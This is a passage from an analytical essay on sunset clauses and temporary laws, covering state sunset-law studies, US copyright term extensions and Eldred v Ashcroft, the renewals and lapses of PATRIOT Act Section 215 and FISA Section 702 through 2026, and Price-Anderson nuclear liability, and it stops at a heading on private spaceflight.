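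Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make a much larger claim in *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025). Using data on US states from 1963 to 2022, they compared the change in a state after it adopted a sunset law with the change over the same years in states that had not adopted one, a method called difference-in-differences. In his summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adopting a sunset law is associated with a rise of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, in real economic output per person within ten years. *New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works, gives a range of 27 to 60% for laws that provide for agency reviews.

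These numbers are hard to believe as the effect of the laws alone. A 27% gain over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, enough to double a typical American growth rate, even though the boards that legislatures ended were mostly small. So many states adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1982 that few remained for comparison. Any other difference between the two groups in those years, such as how rising oil prices affected them, could be counted as an effect of the laws. Quandt acknowledges that the average effect becomes meaningfully smaller after excluding poorly matched states, and that some groups of adopters show negative effects.

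Tennessee's result is more modest and easier to interpret. Since 1991, new administrative rules there have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. Jones and Quandt compared the state with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to resemble it before the change, and found a gain of about $3,000 per person. New Hampshire and Utah had positive but inconclusive results. One clear success among so few states could be luck. However, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a separate study of all fifty states, found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of state regulation.

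Jones and Quandt think the gains come from a single round of "cleaning house". Early reviews remove the agencies nobody would defend, and later ones find less to cut because the surviving agencies have learned how to pass review. If so, renewal rates should rise with each round, and a sunset law's early record is a poor guide to its later effect.

### Do end dates help laws pass?

A sunset clause may matter most before a law exists, by winning votes for it. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel tested this in *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015) with a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007–2009). As Underhill and Ayres report, about 31% of the bills had a time limit. Of those, 13% became law, compared with 5% of permanent bills. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel estimated that the sunset clause itself raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60%, or 20% if the bill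 already contained another one.

Based on these percentages, the comparison covers about 40 temporary laws and 35 permanent ones, all from a single Congress. Time-limited bills may also have been easier to pass for other reasons. Some bills, such as those that renew funding for existing programmes, are usually temporary and have broad support. A record of which bills passed also doesn't show whose minds the clause changed.

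Underhill and Ayres tried to find that out with an experiment in autumn 2019. They recruited 1,639 American adults online and described to each one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some proposals leaned liberal, such as legalising supervised sites for drug use, some leaned conservative, such as tougher penalties for possession, and the rest were neutral. One group read about a law with no end date. Another read that the law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, and a third that it would expire unless the health department certified that it had worked.

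Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. On a seven-point scale, average support for conservative laws rose from 3.54 without an end date to 3.87 with a standard sunset and 3.92 with a conditional one. For liberal laws the figures were 4.75, 4.49 and 4.68. An end date made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones, which Underhill and Ayres call a "sucker effect".

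The researchers had not predicted the asymmetry, and it comes from subgroups too small for a reliable test. Among all participants expected to dislike the law they read about, liberals and conservatives together, a sunset clause did not raise support. Liberals also cared more than conservatives did about the goals in both topics. The participants were not legislators, who know from experience how often Congress renews things. The asymmetry may reflect different expectations of renewal. Conservatives thought it more likely than liberals did that Congress would keep a law with an end date even if it failed (3.60 against 2.93 on the same scale), and people who expect a renewal have little reason to give up anything for a sunset clause.

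Experiments in Israel suggest that people are more willing to extend a rights-restricting policy than to adopt it in the first place. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about a policy of allowing physical force in the interrogation of terrorism suspects. The policy had 59.2% approval as a new proposal and 74.8% when it was already in force and up for extension. Whether it had been in force for six months or five years made no difference. Nobody had told the participants whether the policy worked, but some may have assumed that it did because the government wanted to continue it.

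The end date did less to raise initial approval. Participants who saw only a temporary version approved it about as often as those who saw only a permanent one, but about 11% of those who rejected the first version they saw accepted a shorter one. In a later experiment, Motsenok and colleagues let 395 people choose between rejecting the policy, approving it for a limited time and approving it permanently. Of these, 43.8% chose a temporary option, 38.7% rejected the policy and 17.5% approved it permanently. Most of those who chose a temporary option took the shortest one available, whether that was six months or a year, so they seem to have wanted a compromise rather than judged how long the policy was needed.

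If an end date helps a law pass but makes little difference later, it can leave more laws in force than there would have been without it. Suppose a bill has a 5% chance of passing as a permanent law, and a sunset clause raises that to 8%, in line with Fagan and Bilgel's estimate. The chance that the law passes and survives its first renewal is then 8% multiplied by the renewal rate, which is higher than 5% if legislators renew more than 62.5% of such laws.

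Baugus and Bose's states renewed about 79% of their boards, which gives 6.3% after one renewal, 5% after two and 3.9% after three. The clause therefore favours the law's supporters until the third renewal and its opponents from then on. Without Ohio, the renewal rate is about 89%, and the clause doesn't favour opponents until the fifth renewal, which would come 60 years after the law passed if reviews were held every 12 years, as in Texas. The calculation applies a renewal rate for state boards to acts of Congress, leaves out the chance that a later Congress repeals the permanent law, and treats each renewal as independent of the last.

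## Copyright terms: repeated extension, and the extension that did not come

When a copyright's term ends, the work enters the public domain, where anyone may copy, perform or adapt it, unless Congress has passed a law extending the term. This default should protect the public, since blocking a law is easier than passing one, but each time Congress lengthened the general term, up to and including 1998, it extended existing copyrights as well as future ones. Congress passed no extension before the next deadline, at the end of 2018, and the affected works entered the public domain.

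### How the term grew

The majority opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Eldred v Ashcroft* (2003), the case that tested the 1998 extension, sets out the sequence.

| Date | Term for new works | What existing works received |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 14 years from publication, renewable for 14 | The same term |
| 1831 | 28 years, renewable for 14 (42 in all) | The new term, if still in their first term |
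| 1909 | 28 years, renewable for 28 (56 in all) | The new term |
| 1962–1974 | No change | Nine short extensions of existing copyrights |
| 1976 | Author's life plus 50 years, or 75 from publication for most works made for an employer | 75 years from publication |
| 1998 | Author's life plus 70 years, or 95 from publication for most works made for an employer | 95 years from publication |

The government told the court that the nine short acts were only placeholders while Congress rewrote the whole copyright statute. But they also kept works out of the public domain. The copyright in a song from late 1906, for example, was due to expire in late 1962. The short acts kept it alive until the 1976 Act extended it to the end of 1981.

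The table understates the effect of ending renewal. Before 1976, an owner who wanted the second term had to apply for it and pay a few dollars. A study from the early 1960s found that fewer than 15% did, so most works entered the public domain after 28 years. The 1976 Act reversed this default for new works by dropping renewal and giving them all the full term automatically. For the typical book, whose owner would not have applied, protection rose from 28 years to the author's lifetime plus 50 years.

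### The works of 1923

Kahlil Gibran's *The Prophet*, Charlie Chaplin's film *A Woman in Paris* and the song "Yes! We Have No Bananas" all came out in 1923. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Public Domain is So Hungry* (2018), a post on a law professors' blog, traces the copyrights in works from that year. With renewal, they were due to expire in 1979, after 56 years. The 1976 Act postponed expiry to 1 January 1999. The 1998 Act became law on 27 October 1998, about two months before that date, and postponed expiry again to 1 January 2019.

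The owners therefore received 39 years more than the longest term available when the works appeared. Gibran had died in 1931, so neither extension could affect what he wrote. Extending the term for existing works moves money from readers to owners and delays when others may use the works. It can bring a benefit only if the owners look after old works better than the public would.

### Who wanted the 1998 Act

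In 1993 the European Union told its members to protect works for the author's life plus 70 years and to deny the longer term to works from countries that did not grant it themselves. Unless Congress matched the term, American owners would miss twenty years of European royalties. The head of the US Copyright Office told a House hearing in 1995 that this was why the bill proposed life plus 70. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *What happens when books enter the public domain* (2019) also calls the European term the main driver. But the European term cannot explain the whole Act, because Congress also raised the term for corporate works from 75 years to 95, while Europe protected them for only 70.

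Opponents nicknamed the law the Mickey Mouse Protection Act. Disney lobbied for it and spent $1.5 million on lobbying in 1997, according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago website on economics and politics. Rosen (2025) argues in *The Steamboat Willie Smokescreen* that Disney was one supporter among many, and that the special push came from songwriters and their families working through ASCAP, which collects their royalties. Bob Dylan, Don Henley and Quincy Jones were among the musicians who gave evidence or wrote letters in support.

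The most effective resistance came from the National Restaurant Association and its allies in Congress, who refused to let the bill through unless bars and restaurants could play music from radio and television without paying for it. They got a broad exemption. The Senate then passed the bill by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote, both on 7 October 1998, so there is no record of how individual members voted.

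The 1998 Act also gave the public a small concession. Libraries and archives may copy a published work for preservation or research during the last 20 years of its term, provided that nobody is exploiting it commercially and no copy is available at a reasonable price. This is little in return for 20 more years of exclusive rights, and for existing works the Act comes close to a pure case of erosion. The bargaining fits the theory of concentrated gains and scattered losses, since the restaurants were organised and ordinary readers were not.

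### What twenty more years are worth

Eric Eldred, who published public-domain books on the internet, challenged the Act in court. Seventeen economists, including five Nobel laureates and people as far apart politically as Kenneth Arrow and Milton Friedman, filed a brief supporting him. Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002) argued in *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* that an author decides whether to write a book by comparing the cost of writing it with the royalties it will bring, and that royalties in the distant future count for very little.

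At an interest rate r, a dollar paid n years from now is worth 1/(1+r)ⁿ today. A dollar a year for n years is therefore worth

(1 − (1+r)⁻ⁿ) / r.

Suppose an author writes a book, lives for 30 more years and earns the same royalty every year. The old law protected the book for 80 years and the new one for 100. At 7% interest, a dollar a year is worth $14.22 over 80 years and $14.27 over 100, so the extra 20 years add less than five cents, or 0.33%. A perpetual copyright would be worth $14.29, only 0.12% more than the 100-year one.

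Assuming constant royalties overstates the extension's value, because most works stop selling. The brief cites a Congressional Research Service study of renewed copyrights, which found that only 11% of books, 12% of musical works and 26% of films still had any commercial value in 1998.

The interest rate matters more. At 3%, the same formula gives a gain of about 4.6%, compared with 0.33% at 7%. Akerlof and colleagues defend 7% by arguing that income from creative work is very uncertain and that investors demand a higher return on risky income. That is reasonable for a new novel, and even 4.6% is a modest rise in pay for a book that will probably earn nothing after a few years.

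The extension hardly changed an author's reasons for writing, but it greatly raised the value of old copyrights that still sold. In 1999, an owner who expected one last annual payment of a dollar held a right worth about 93 cents. With twenty more payments to follow, it was worth about $10.84 at the same 7% discount rate, more than eleven times as much. That made a lobbying campaign well worthwhile for anyone who owned a 1923 copyright with continuing sales.

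Akerlof and colleagues found that extending copyright on existing works had no significant benefit to offset its cost. They rejected the argument that owners would spend the extra money on new projects, because a profit-seeking company already funds every project that it expects to repay the cost of capital, and can borrow if it lacks the cash. A windfall therefore does not change which films it makes. They also argued that the hope of further extensions would not make authors work harder now, because even a certain promise of perpetual copyright would add at most 0.12%. The costs would begin at once, since owners would go on charging more than the cost of a copy, and anyone who wanted to build on an old work would have to find its owner and negotiate.

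### The reply to the economists

Liebowitz and Margolis (2004), in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, agreed that extending an old copyright cannot lead to the creation of a new work. Their objections concern new works and the care of old ones.

Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a small rise in pay can still produce many more books if many writers are close to finding writing worthwhile. Readers would enjoy those books immediately, while the cost of the longer monopoly on them would come decades later. The logic is correct, and it exposes a gap in the brief, which measures the royalties and assumes that a tiny increase must have a tiny effect. But supply would have to respond very strongly to produce many more books. If it rose in proportion to pay, 0.33% more pay would bring 0.33% more books. Getting 5% more books would take a response 15 times as strong. Liebowitz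 and Margolis offer no estimate of the response and say that economists do not have one.

They do offer data on how long books last. In the 1980s Liebowitz collected 236 titles from the 1920s, all either best-sellers or books reviewed in *Book Review Digest*. After 58 years, 41% of the titles were still in print, and the rate for best-sellers was 54%. Most books go out of print early because they never had much of a market, so the low renewal rates are a poor guide to how long the few books that earn most of the money last. This does not raise the 0.33%, though, because the economists had already assumed that every book goes on earning the same royalty for a hundred years.

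The argument most relevant to old works is about stewardship. The film of *The Grinch* cost more than $125 million to make, and Liebowitz and Margolis ask what would have happened to that investment if the character had appeared in pornography or cigarette advertisements. An owner can prevent such uses, and can keep an image from becoming tiresome by limiting how often it appears. They compare a work without an owner to a lake that anyone may fish, where each user ignores the harm to the others.

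They also think the brief exaggerates the burden on later artists, because copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas, and the law allows parody and criticism. Their example is Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone*, which retells *Gone with the Wind* from the viewpoint of the black characters. The owners of the original obtained an injunction, and an appeals court later found Randall's use fair. The case supports their legal argument, but Randall had to win a lawsuit before she could rely on that protection.

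### Why the Supreme Court allowed it

The Constitution lets Congress protect authors only "for limited Times". Eldred's lawyers argued that the limit in force when an author obtains a copyright is fixed from then on. Otherwise, they said, Congress could make copyright perpetual by adding twenty years every twenty years. They did not claim that life plus 70 years was too long for new works.

In January 2003 the court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that "limited" means confined within bounds, not unalterable, so a term that is limited for new works is also limited for existing ones. Congress had treated existing and future copyrights alike since 1790, and the court gave that practice great weight. The majority saw no sign that Congress was attempting to create perpetual copyright by instalments. It left the wisdom of the law to Congress, however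 "debatable or arguably unwise" the policy.

Eldred also argued that copyright is an exchange in which the public grants a limited monopoly and later receives the work, so a longer monopoly requires something more from the author. The majority answered that two centuries of practice had made extensions part of the exchange. It reasoned that an author who obtained a copyright in the previous 170 years could expect the term then in force and any extension that Congress passed during that term.

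That answer is good law, but it leaves the public with almost nothing from the bargain. If every author's copyright includes whatever Congress may add later, no extension can break the bargain, and the end date is only a forecast. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that the new term was worth 99.8% of a perpetual one. The majority replied that on the same assumptions the 1976 term was worth 99.4% and the 1909 term 97.7%, so his argument would count against those laws too. The figures also support the economists, because if the 1909 term of 56 years already gave authors nearly all the incentive copyright can give, neither later extension could add much.

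### What happened to the old works

Supporters of the 1998 Act had told Congress that works need owners to survive. "A public domain work is an orphan," Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, testified, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. The Act unintentionally created a good test of that claim. It stopped copyrights from expiring for twenty years, so researchers could compare works from 1922, which were in the public domain, with works from 1923, which still had owners.

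Buccafusco and Heald (2012), in *Do Bad Things Happen When Works Enter the Public Domain?*, looked for audiobooks of 171 best-selling novels from 1913–1922, which were in the public domain, and 174 from 1923–1932, which were still under copyright. The public-domain novels were twice as likely to have an audiobook. Among novels that had stayed popular, they were 20% more likely to have one. Average prices were almost the same in both groups, which counts against the idea that overuse had worn out the public-domain titles. Buccafusco and Heald also paid people online to listen to extracts and rate them. A bad recording lowered listeners' opinion of the book, as the stewardship argument implies, but recordings of public-domain novels were no worse than the others.

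This evidence is strong for audiobooks and weaker for other kinds of work. Written Description (2012), a blog on patent and copyright research, noted that nobody has to listen to an audiobook, so the public cannot tire of one as it might of a song used in every advertisement. The study also did not test what would happen to a cartoon character such as the Grinch.

Heald (2014), in *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared*, studied printed books using a random sample of 2,266 new fiction titles on sale at Amazon, which contained more books from the 1880s than from the 1980s. This suggests that books disappear from shops some years after publication and return when their copyright ends. In The Illusion of More's *Don't Blame Disposability on Copyright*, a critic of the study objects that a free classic may have hundreds of editions and so is more likely to appear in a random sample. Heald removed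 duplicate editions from the initial 7,000 titles, but that does not fully correct the bias, which could account for part of the gap. The bias does not affect the audiobook study, which started from a fixed list of novels. Heald also found a different pattern for old hit songs, many of which remained available on iTunes and YouTube whatever their copyright status.

Evidence on films is thinner. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites an estimate that 75% of silent films are lost and counts this among the harms of the long freeze, but much of the loss came before 1998, as early film stock decayed and studios threw prints away. The Congressional Research Service figures are more useful. If 26% of renewed films still had commercial value, Congress kept about three films without commercial value under copyright for every one that had it.

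### Why no bill came in 2018

Critics of the 1998 Act had predicted that Congress would extend the term again when the twenty years it added were up. In 2013 the Washington Post called another lobbying push "almost inevitable". But no member of the 2017–2018 Congress introduced a bill to extend the term, and on 1 January 2019 works published in 1923 entered the public domain. Another year's works have followed each January, including Disney's first Mickey Mouse cartoon, *Steamboat Willie*, in 2024.

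Campaigners credit public protest for the lack of another extension. In 2011 Congress was close to passing the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), which would have given copyright owners new powers against websites. In January 2012 Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went dark in protest, and Congress dropped the bill. *Is Copyright Term Extension Finally Done?*, from Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, argues that the protest changed the politics of copyright for good, and EFF makes the same claim. Both groups campaigned against SOPA and have an interest in the result, but the Volokh Conspiracy post, by a law professor who opposed the 1998 Act, gives the same account.

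The industry's own statements are consistent with this account but do not prove it. In January 2018 the Recording Industry Association of America said that a further extension was "not something we are pursuing", and the film studios' association said that it knew of no proposals. Techdirt's *Copyright Maximalists Throw In The Towel On Term Extension* described the Authors Guild's position as the most surprising, because the Guild had long wanted stronger copyright. The Guild now opposed an extension because many of its members use older works, and it said it would probably support a return to life plus 50 "if it were politically feasible". The Guild risked little by saying this, because nobody expected Congress to attempt such a change, which would have deprived American authors of twenty years of protection in Europe.

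Rosen argues instead that the industry had stopped caring about longer terms. By then its dispute was with online platforms such as YouTube, which a separate 1998 law shields from liability for what users upload if they remove infringing copies on request. When the Copyright Office asked for comments on that shield at the end of 2015, it received more than 92,000. In 2022 senators introduced a bill to reform the shield, and copyright owners welcomed it. Rosen sympathizes with creators against the platforms, but the record supports him here. The industry kept lobbying Congress after SOPA's defeat, but about platform liability rather than copyright terms.

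The low commercial value of most old works cannot fully explain why no extension came in 2018, because their value was just as low in 1998. In 1998, adding twenty years to the American term also brought twenty more years of royalties in Europe. In 2018, however, the European term was still life plus 70, so a longer American term would have earned nothing there. A few companies with valuable characters would have gained from an extension, but they could also use trademark law, which has no fixed term. EFF expects Disney and others to try to stretch trademark law to keep control of old characters.

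The opponents had changed too. Readers in 1998 were scattered, unlike the companies behind the SOPA protest, some of which were far larger than any film studio. Rosen values Google's parent company at over two trillion dollars in April 2024 and Disney at about 200 billion. An extension in 2018 would have been a hard fight for a small reward. Because both the difficulty and the reward had changed since 1998, it is impossible to tell from the outcome which change was decisive. The small reward looks slightly more important, because in its lobbying over online platforms the industry took on the same powerful opponents for something it valued more.

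### The longer term abroad

American copyright owners depended less on Congress for longer terms abroad. Kluwer Copyright Blog describes how the United States spread the life-plus-70 term through free trade agreements after 1998. In a trade agreement, a government can accept a longer copyright term in return for market access for other goods, such as beef or cars, so its public gets something in exchange, though not from the copyright owners.

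Attempts to lengthen copyright terms through trade agreements have had mixed results. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among countries around the Pacific, at first required members with shorter terms to add 20 years. When the United States withdrew, the other members suspended that clause, which suggests that few of them had wanted it. In early 2018 the European Union was pressing the South American bloc Mercosur for the same increase, but Mercosur preferred life plus 50 years. Creative Commons was confident then that Canada would not give way in its talks with the United States and Mexico, but Canada later agreed to add the 20 years.

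### What one country's statutes can show

American statutes give the exact dates and works that each extension covered, so there is no dispute about how far the limit moved. They are a poor basis for predicting the next change. Congress extended copyright only twice between 1790 and 1962, then passed eleven extending acts in the 36 years to 1998 and none in the 28 years since. Before 1962, Congress left the term unchanged for at least 41 years at a time, so the present pause could be a lasting change or an ordinary interval.

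For comparison, Parliament in eighteenth-century England rejected a proposal to lengthen existing copyrights. The US Supreme Court majority attributed this to distrust of the London booksellers, whose guild had once held a legal monopoly on printing. On that reading, legislators refused because they could see who would profit. Statute books don't include rejected bills or bills that nobody proposed, so explanations of why the US did not extend copyright terms in 2018 rest on press statements, lobbying over other laws, and the memories of people who took sides.

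## Temporary powers and temporary protections: surveillance, nuclear liability and private spaceflight

Congress let copyright's 2018 deadline pass without a bill, but it has repeatedly renewed other temporary laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a 2008 amendment to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gave intelligence agencies temporary powers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave the nuclear industry temporary protection from unlimited liability, and a 2004 law gave private spaceflight companies temporary protection from passenger safety rules.

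### Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act

Before 2001, FISA let investigators demand business records only from transport and communications carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and only if they had specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible thing" and dropped the need for such facts. Liu's (2021) report for Congress, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, lists at least eight laws that moved Section 215's end date.

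When Congress renewed the expiring PATRIOT Act sections in March 2006, it made 14 of the 16 permanent. It kept end dates on the other two, Section 215 and "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones. It also kept one on a 2004 "lone wolf" provision that lets investigators watch a foreign terrorism suspect without linking the suspect to any group. The law tightened Section 215 slightly by requiring investigators to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant and by letting companies challenge orders before a judge.

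In the same year, the government began using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked documents. Between 2006 and the leak, Congress postponed the end date four times, by anywhere from about two months to four years. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew of the programme from classified briefings, could only hint at it in the debates.

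The first deadline after the leak was 1 June 2015. The House had passed a reform, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 votes to 88, but Senate leaders wanted to renew the powers unchanged. The powers lapsed for a day before the Senate passed the reform by 67 to 32. Under the reform, investigators had to name a person, account, address or device, and could no longer ask for all the records of a phone company or a region. In terrorism cases they could also get the call records of numbers in contact with the named one. In Liu's example, an order naming Alice's phone produces the records of her call to Bob and of Bob's call to Charles.

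The narrower programme worked badly. In June 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and that it was deleting three years of data.

A stopgap spending law then extended all three powers to 15 March 2020. On 11 March the House voted 278 to 136 to extend them through 2023, end the phone-records programme and add other limits. According to Lawfare (2020), a website on national security law, the attorney general supported the bill, but the next day President Trump threatened to veto it. The powers lapsed. On 16 March the Senate passed a 77-day extension, the text of which is in the Congressional Record (2020). Savage (2020) reported in *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools* that the House left Washington on 27 March without taking it up.

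In May the Senate passed an amended version of the House bill by 80 to 16. The law firm Holland & Knight expected a House vote that month (*House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27*, 2020), but the House asked for talks between the chambers instead, and the bill went no further.

Large majorities in both chambers had voted to keep Section 215 in some form, but it ended because they could not agree on one text that the president would sign. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry had cited this as an advantage of end dates. The law now reads as it did in October 2001 and covers four kinds of record.

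A grandfather clause softens the expiry. Investigators may still use all three powers in any investigation that began before the expiry, or for any offence that took place before it. The clause has no end date, so investigators could rely on Section 215 for decades in an inquiry into a long-lived terrorist group.

### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 also grew out of a short-lived law. After the 2001 attacks, the Bush administration collected communications between Americans and foreigners without FISA orders. When the press exposed this in 2005, the administration turned to the FISA court, which in 2007 insisted on approving each target. Officials complained of an "intelligence gap". In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which was to last 180 days. Congress replaced it with Section 702 in July 2008, some months after it had expired. The Congressional Research Service's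 *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that every renewal since has set a new end date, and that amendments to the law have generally come with renewals.

| Law passed | House | Senate | New end date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 293–129 | 69–28 | End of 2012 | Created the power |
| December 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | End of 2017 | None |
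| January 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | End of 2023 | Rules for searching the data, with a court order for some FBI searches in ordinary criminal cases |
| December 2023 | 310–118 | 87–13 | 19 April 2024 | None; part of the annual defence bill |
| April 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | 20 April 2026 | More checks on FBI searches, and a wider power to collect |

The argument at each renewal has been about searches. The agencies may target only foreigners abroad, but they also collect the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners. The FBI can then search the stored data for an American's name or email address without a warrant. In April 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Congress renewed the law for two years, the shortest term of any renewal, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*. The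 Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) considered the short term a win because Congress would soon have to return to the warrant question. By 2026 EFF was complaining that Congress had not used the two years.

### The lapse of June 2026

In April 2026 Congress again ran out of time. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported a ten-day extension without changes, and a second short extension moved the date to 12 June. The House passed a three-year renewal late in April, but it stalled in the Senate.

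President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was due to oversee the agencies. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, with 15 members not voting, and the power lapsed the next day. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that seven Democrats voted in favour and 19 Republicans voted against, among them Thomas Massie, who wanted a warrant rule.

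The vote had little to do with a review of the programme. An end date lets anyone with enough votes use renewal as a bargaining tool for any purpose. Five days after the lapse, Trump used it too, saying he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

Collection continues under the one-year court approval of March 2026 because of the transition clause described in the opening section. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that no court had tested the clause. That is true of the current clause but misleading, because the FISA court has ruled on a similar one. During the 2008 gap, Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under the Protect America Act, which had expired, and the court held that the order was still valid and made Yahoo comply. The Brennan Center adds that Congress later strengthened the wording. The Congressional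 Research Service notes that the clause also preserves companies' protection from lawsuits, which the Republican chairman of Himes's committee had feared would disappear.

Before the lapse, Speaker Mike Johnson had said that roughly 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on Section 702. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry and gave continued collection as a likely reason. The court's approval for that collection runs out on 17 March 2027, and warnings about what the country would lose would not be tested until then.

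As of early December 2026, Congress had not renewed the law. Supporters want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill in the "lame-duck" session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Himes, who is in line to chair the committee, told a reporter that a renewal next year would produce "a very different 702". Baratta (2026) reads this as a reason for Himes to hurry, in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Wyden said that real reform had never felt so close, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. A coalition of 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702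 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a digest published on 4 December, reports that the question was still open on 18 November.

### Which reforms came from the deadlines

The 2015 reform is the best evidence that an end date can force a change. The Snowden leak caused public outrage, but defenders of bulk collection controlled the Senate's agenda and could have blocked a bill to repeal it. They could not block the expiry, so they had to accept the reform to keep the rest of the expiring powers.

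The 2024 law also limits the use of Section 702. An FBI employee now needs a supervisor's or lawyer's approval to search the collected data for an American, and the deputy director's approval to search for a politician or a news organisation. The bureau must audit these searches and, with narrow exceptions, may not search solely for evidence of crime. The law bans "abouts" collection, which gathers messages that merely mention a target.

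The effect of the 2024 limits is harder to judge. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but more than half of the fall came in 2023, after the bureau had tightened its own procedures and before the law passed. The NSA had stopped "abouts" collection in 2017. In both cases Congress wrote into law changes the agencies had already begun, which at least makes it harder for them to go back. The 2024 law also widened the power by adding drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and extending the duty to assist to most companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

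No renewal has added a warrant requirement. The closest thing to one is a February 2025 ruling by a federal district court that the Constitution generally requires a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American. The court still let prosecutors keep the evidence in that case because the agents had acted in good faith.

Deadlines also had no effect on the phone-records programme while most legislators did not know it existed, and they did not remove powers that went unused. Congress extended the lone wolf provision six more times after the Justice Department acknowledged in September 2009 that it had never relied on the provision in an investigation.

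### Nuclear liability: a ten-year measure that will last to 2065

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers together would cover only $60 million per plant, and manufacturers threatened to leave the business. The Price-Anderson Act required each large reactor to carry that $60 million of insurance, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Supporters expected that after ten years of operation, insurers would have enough experience to cover the risk on their own.

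The insurance now has two layers. The operator of the damaged reactor buys a private policy, which has been worth $500 million since 2024. If the claims exceed that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion.

Operators owe nothing beyond that limit. Congress has promised to review any larger accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary, so victims or taxpayers bear the remaining risk.

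| Year | New end date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | August 1967 | Cap of $560 million, $500 million of it from the government |
| 1965 | August 1977 | Government share to fall as private insurance grows |
| 1975 | August 1987 | Operators' pool replaces the government share, at $5 million per reactor |
| 1988 | August 2002 | Pool rises to $63 million per reactor |
| 2003 | December 2003 | None; part of a spending law |
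| 2005 | December 2025 | Pool rises to $95.8 million per reactor |
| 2024 | December 2065 | Cover for government contractors' accidents abroad rises from $500 million to $2 billion |

The expiry date on the nuclear industry's liability protection eroded completely, since the industry was about 67 years old when it received its longest extension. The terms did not erode in the same way. A 1966 amendment made operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The 1975 renewal moved the cost from taxpayers to the industry. By November 1982 the scheme covered 80 reactors. Their $400 million pool and $160 million of private insurance together reached the old liability cap, so the government's share fell to zero. The renewals of 1975, 1988 and 2005 each required the industry to pay more after an accident, and since 1988 the law has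 raised the sum every five years in line with inflation.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because an operator that had to insure against the full damage would pay much higher premiums. Estimates of its value vary widely because they depend on the probability of an accident that has never occurred in the United States. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 a year per reactor in 2008, a small fraction of the cost of running one. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, well within the first layer. But compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has come to several times $16 billion. Defenders say that without the Act, victims could collect only what one company's insurance and assets would cover.

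Twenty-one months before the old expiry date, Congress put the 2024 renewal in a package of annual spending bills that passed the House by 339 to 85 and the Senate by 75 to 22. The two agencies concerned had reviewed the protection and recommended renewal in reports that the 2005 law required. The 40-year extension matches the length of a reactor's first operating licence, and companies planning new designs wanted the certainty. But operators gave up little in return, and Congress will not have to reconsider the bargain until 2065.

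The law has also lapsed several times without much effect, from August 1987 to August 1988 and again for periods between 2002 and 2005. Reactors that already had licences kept their cover for as long as they operated, so a lapse affected only new reactors, and no company was applying to build one in those years.

### The learning period in private spaceflight

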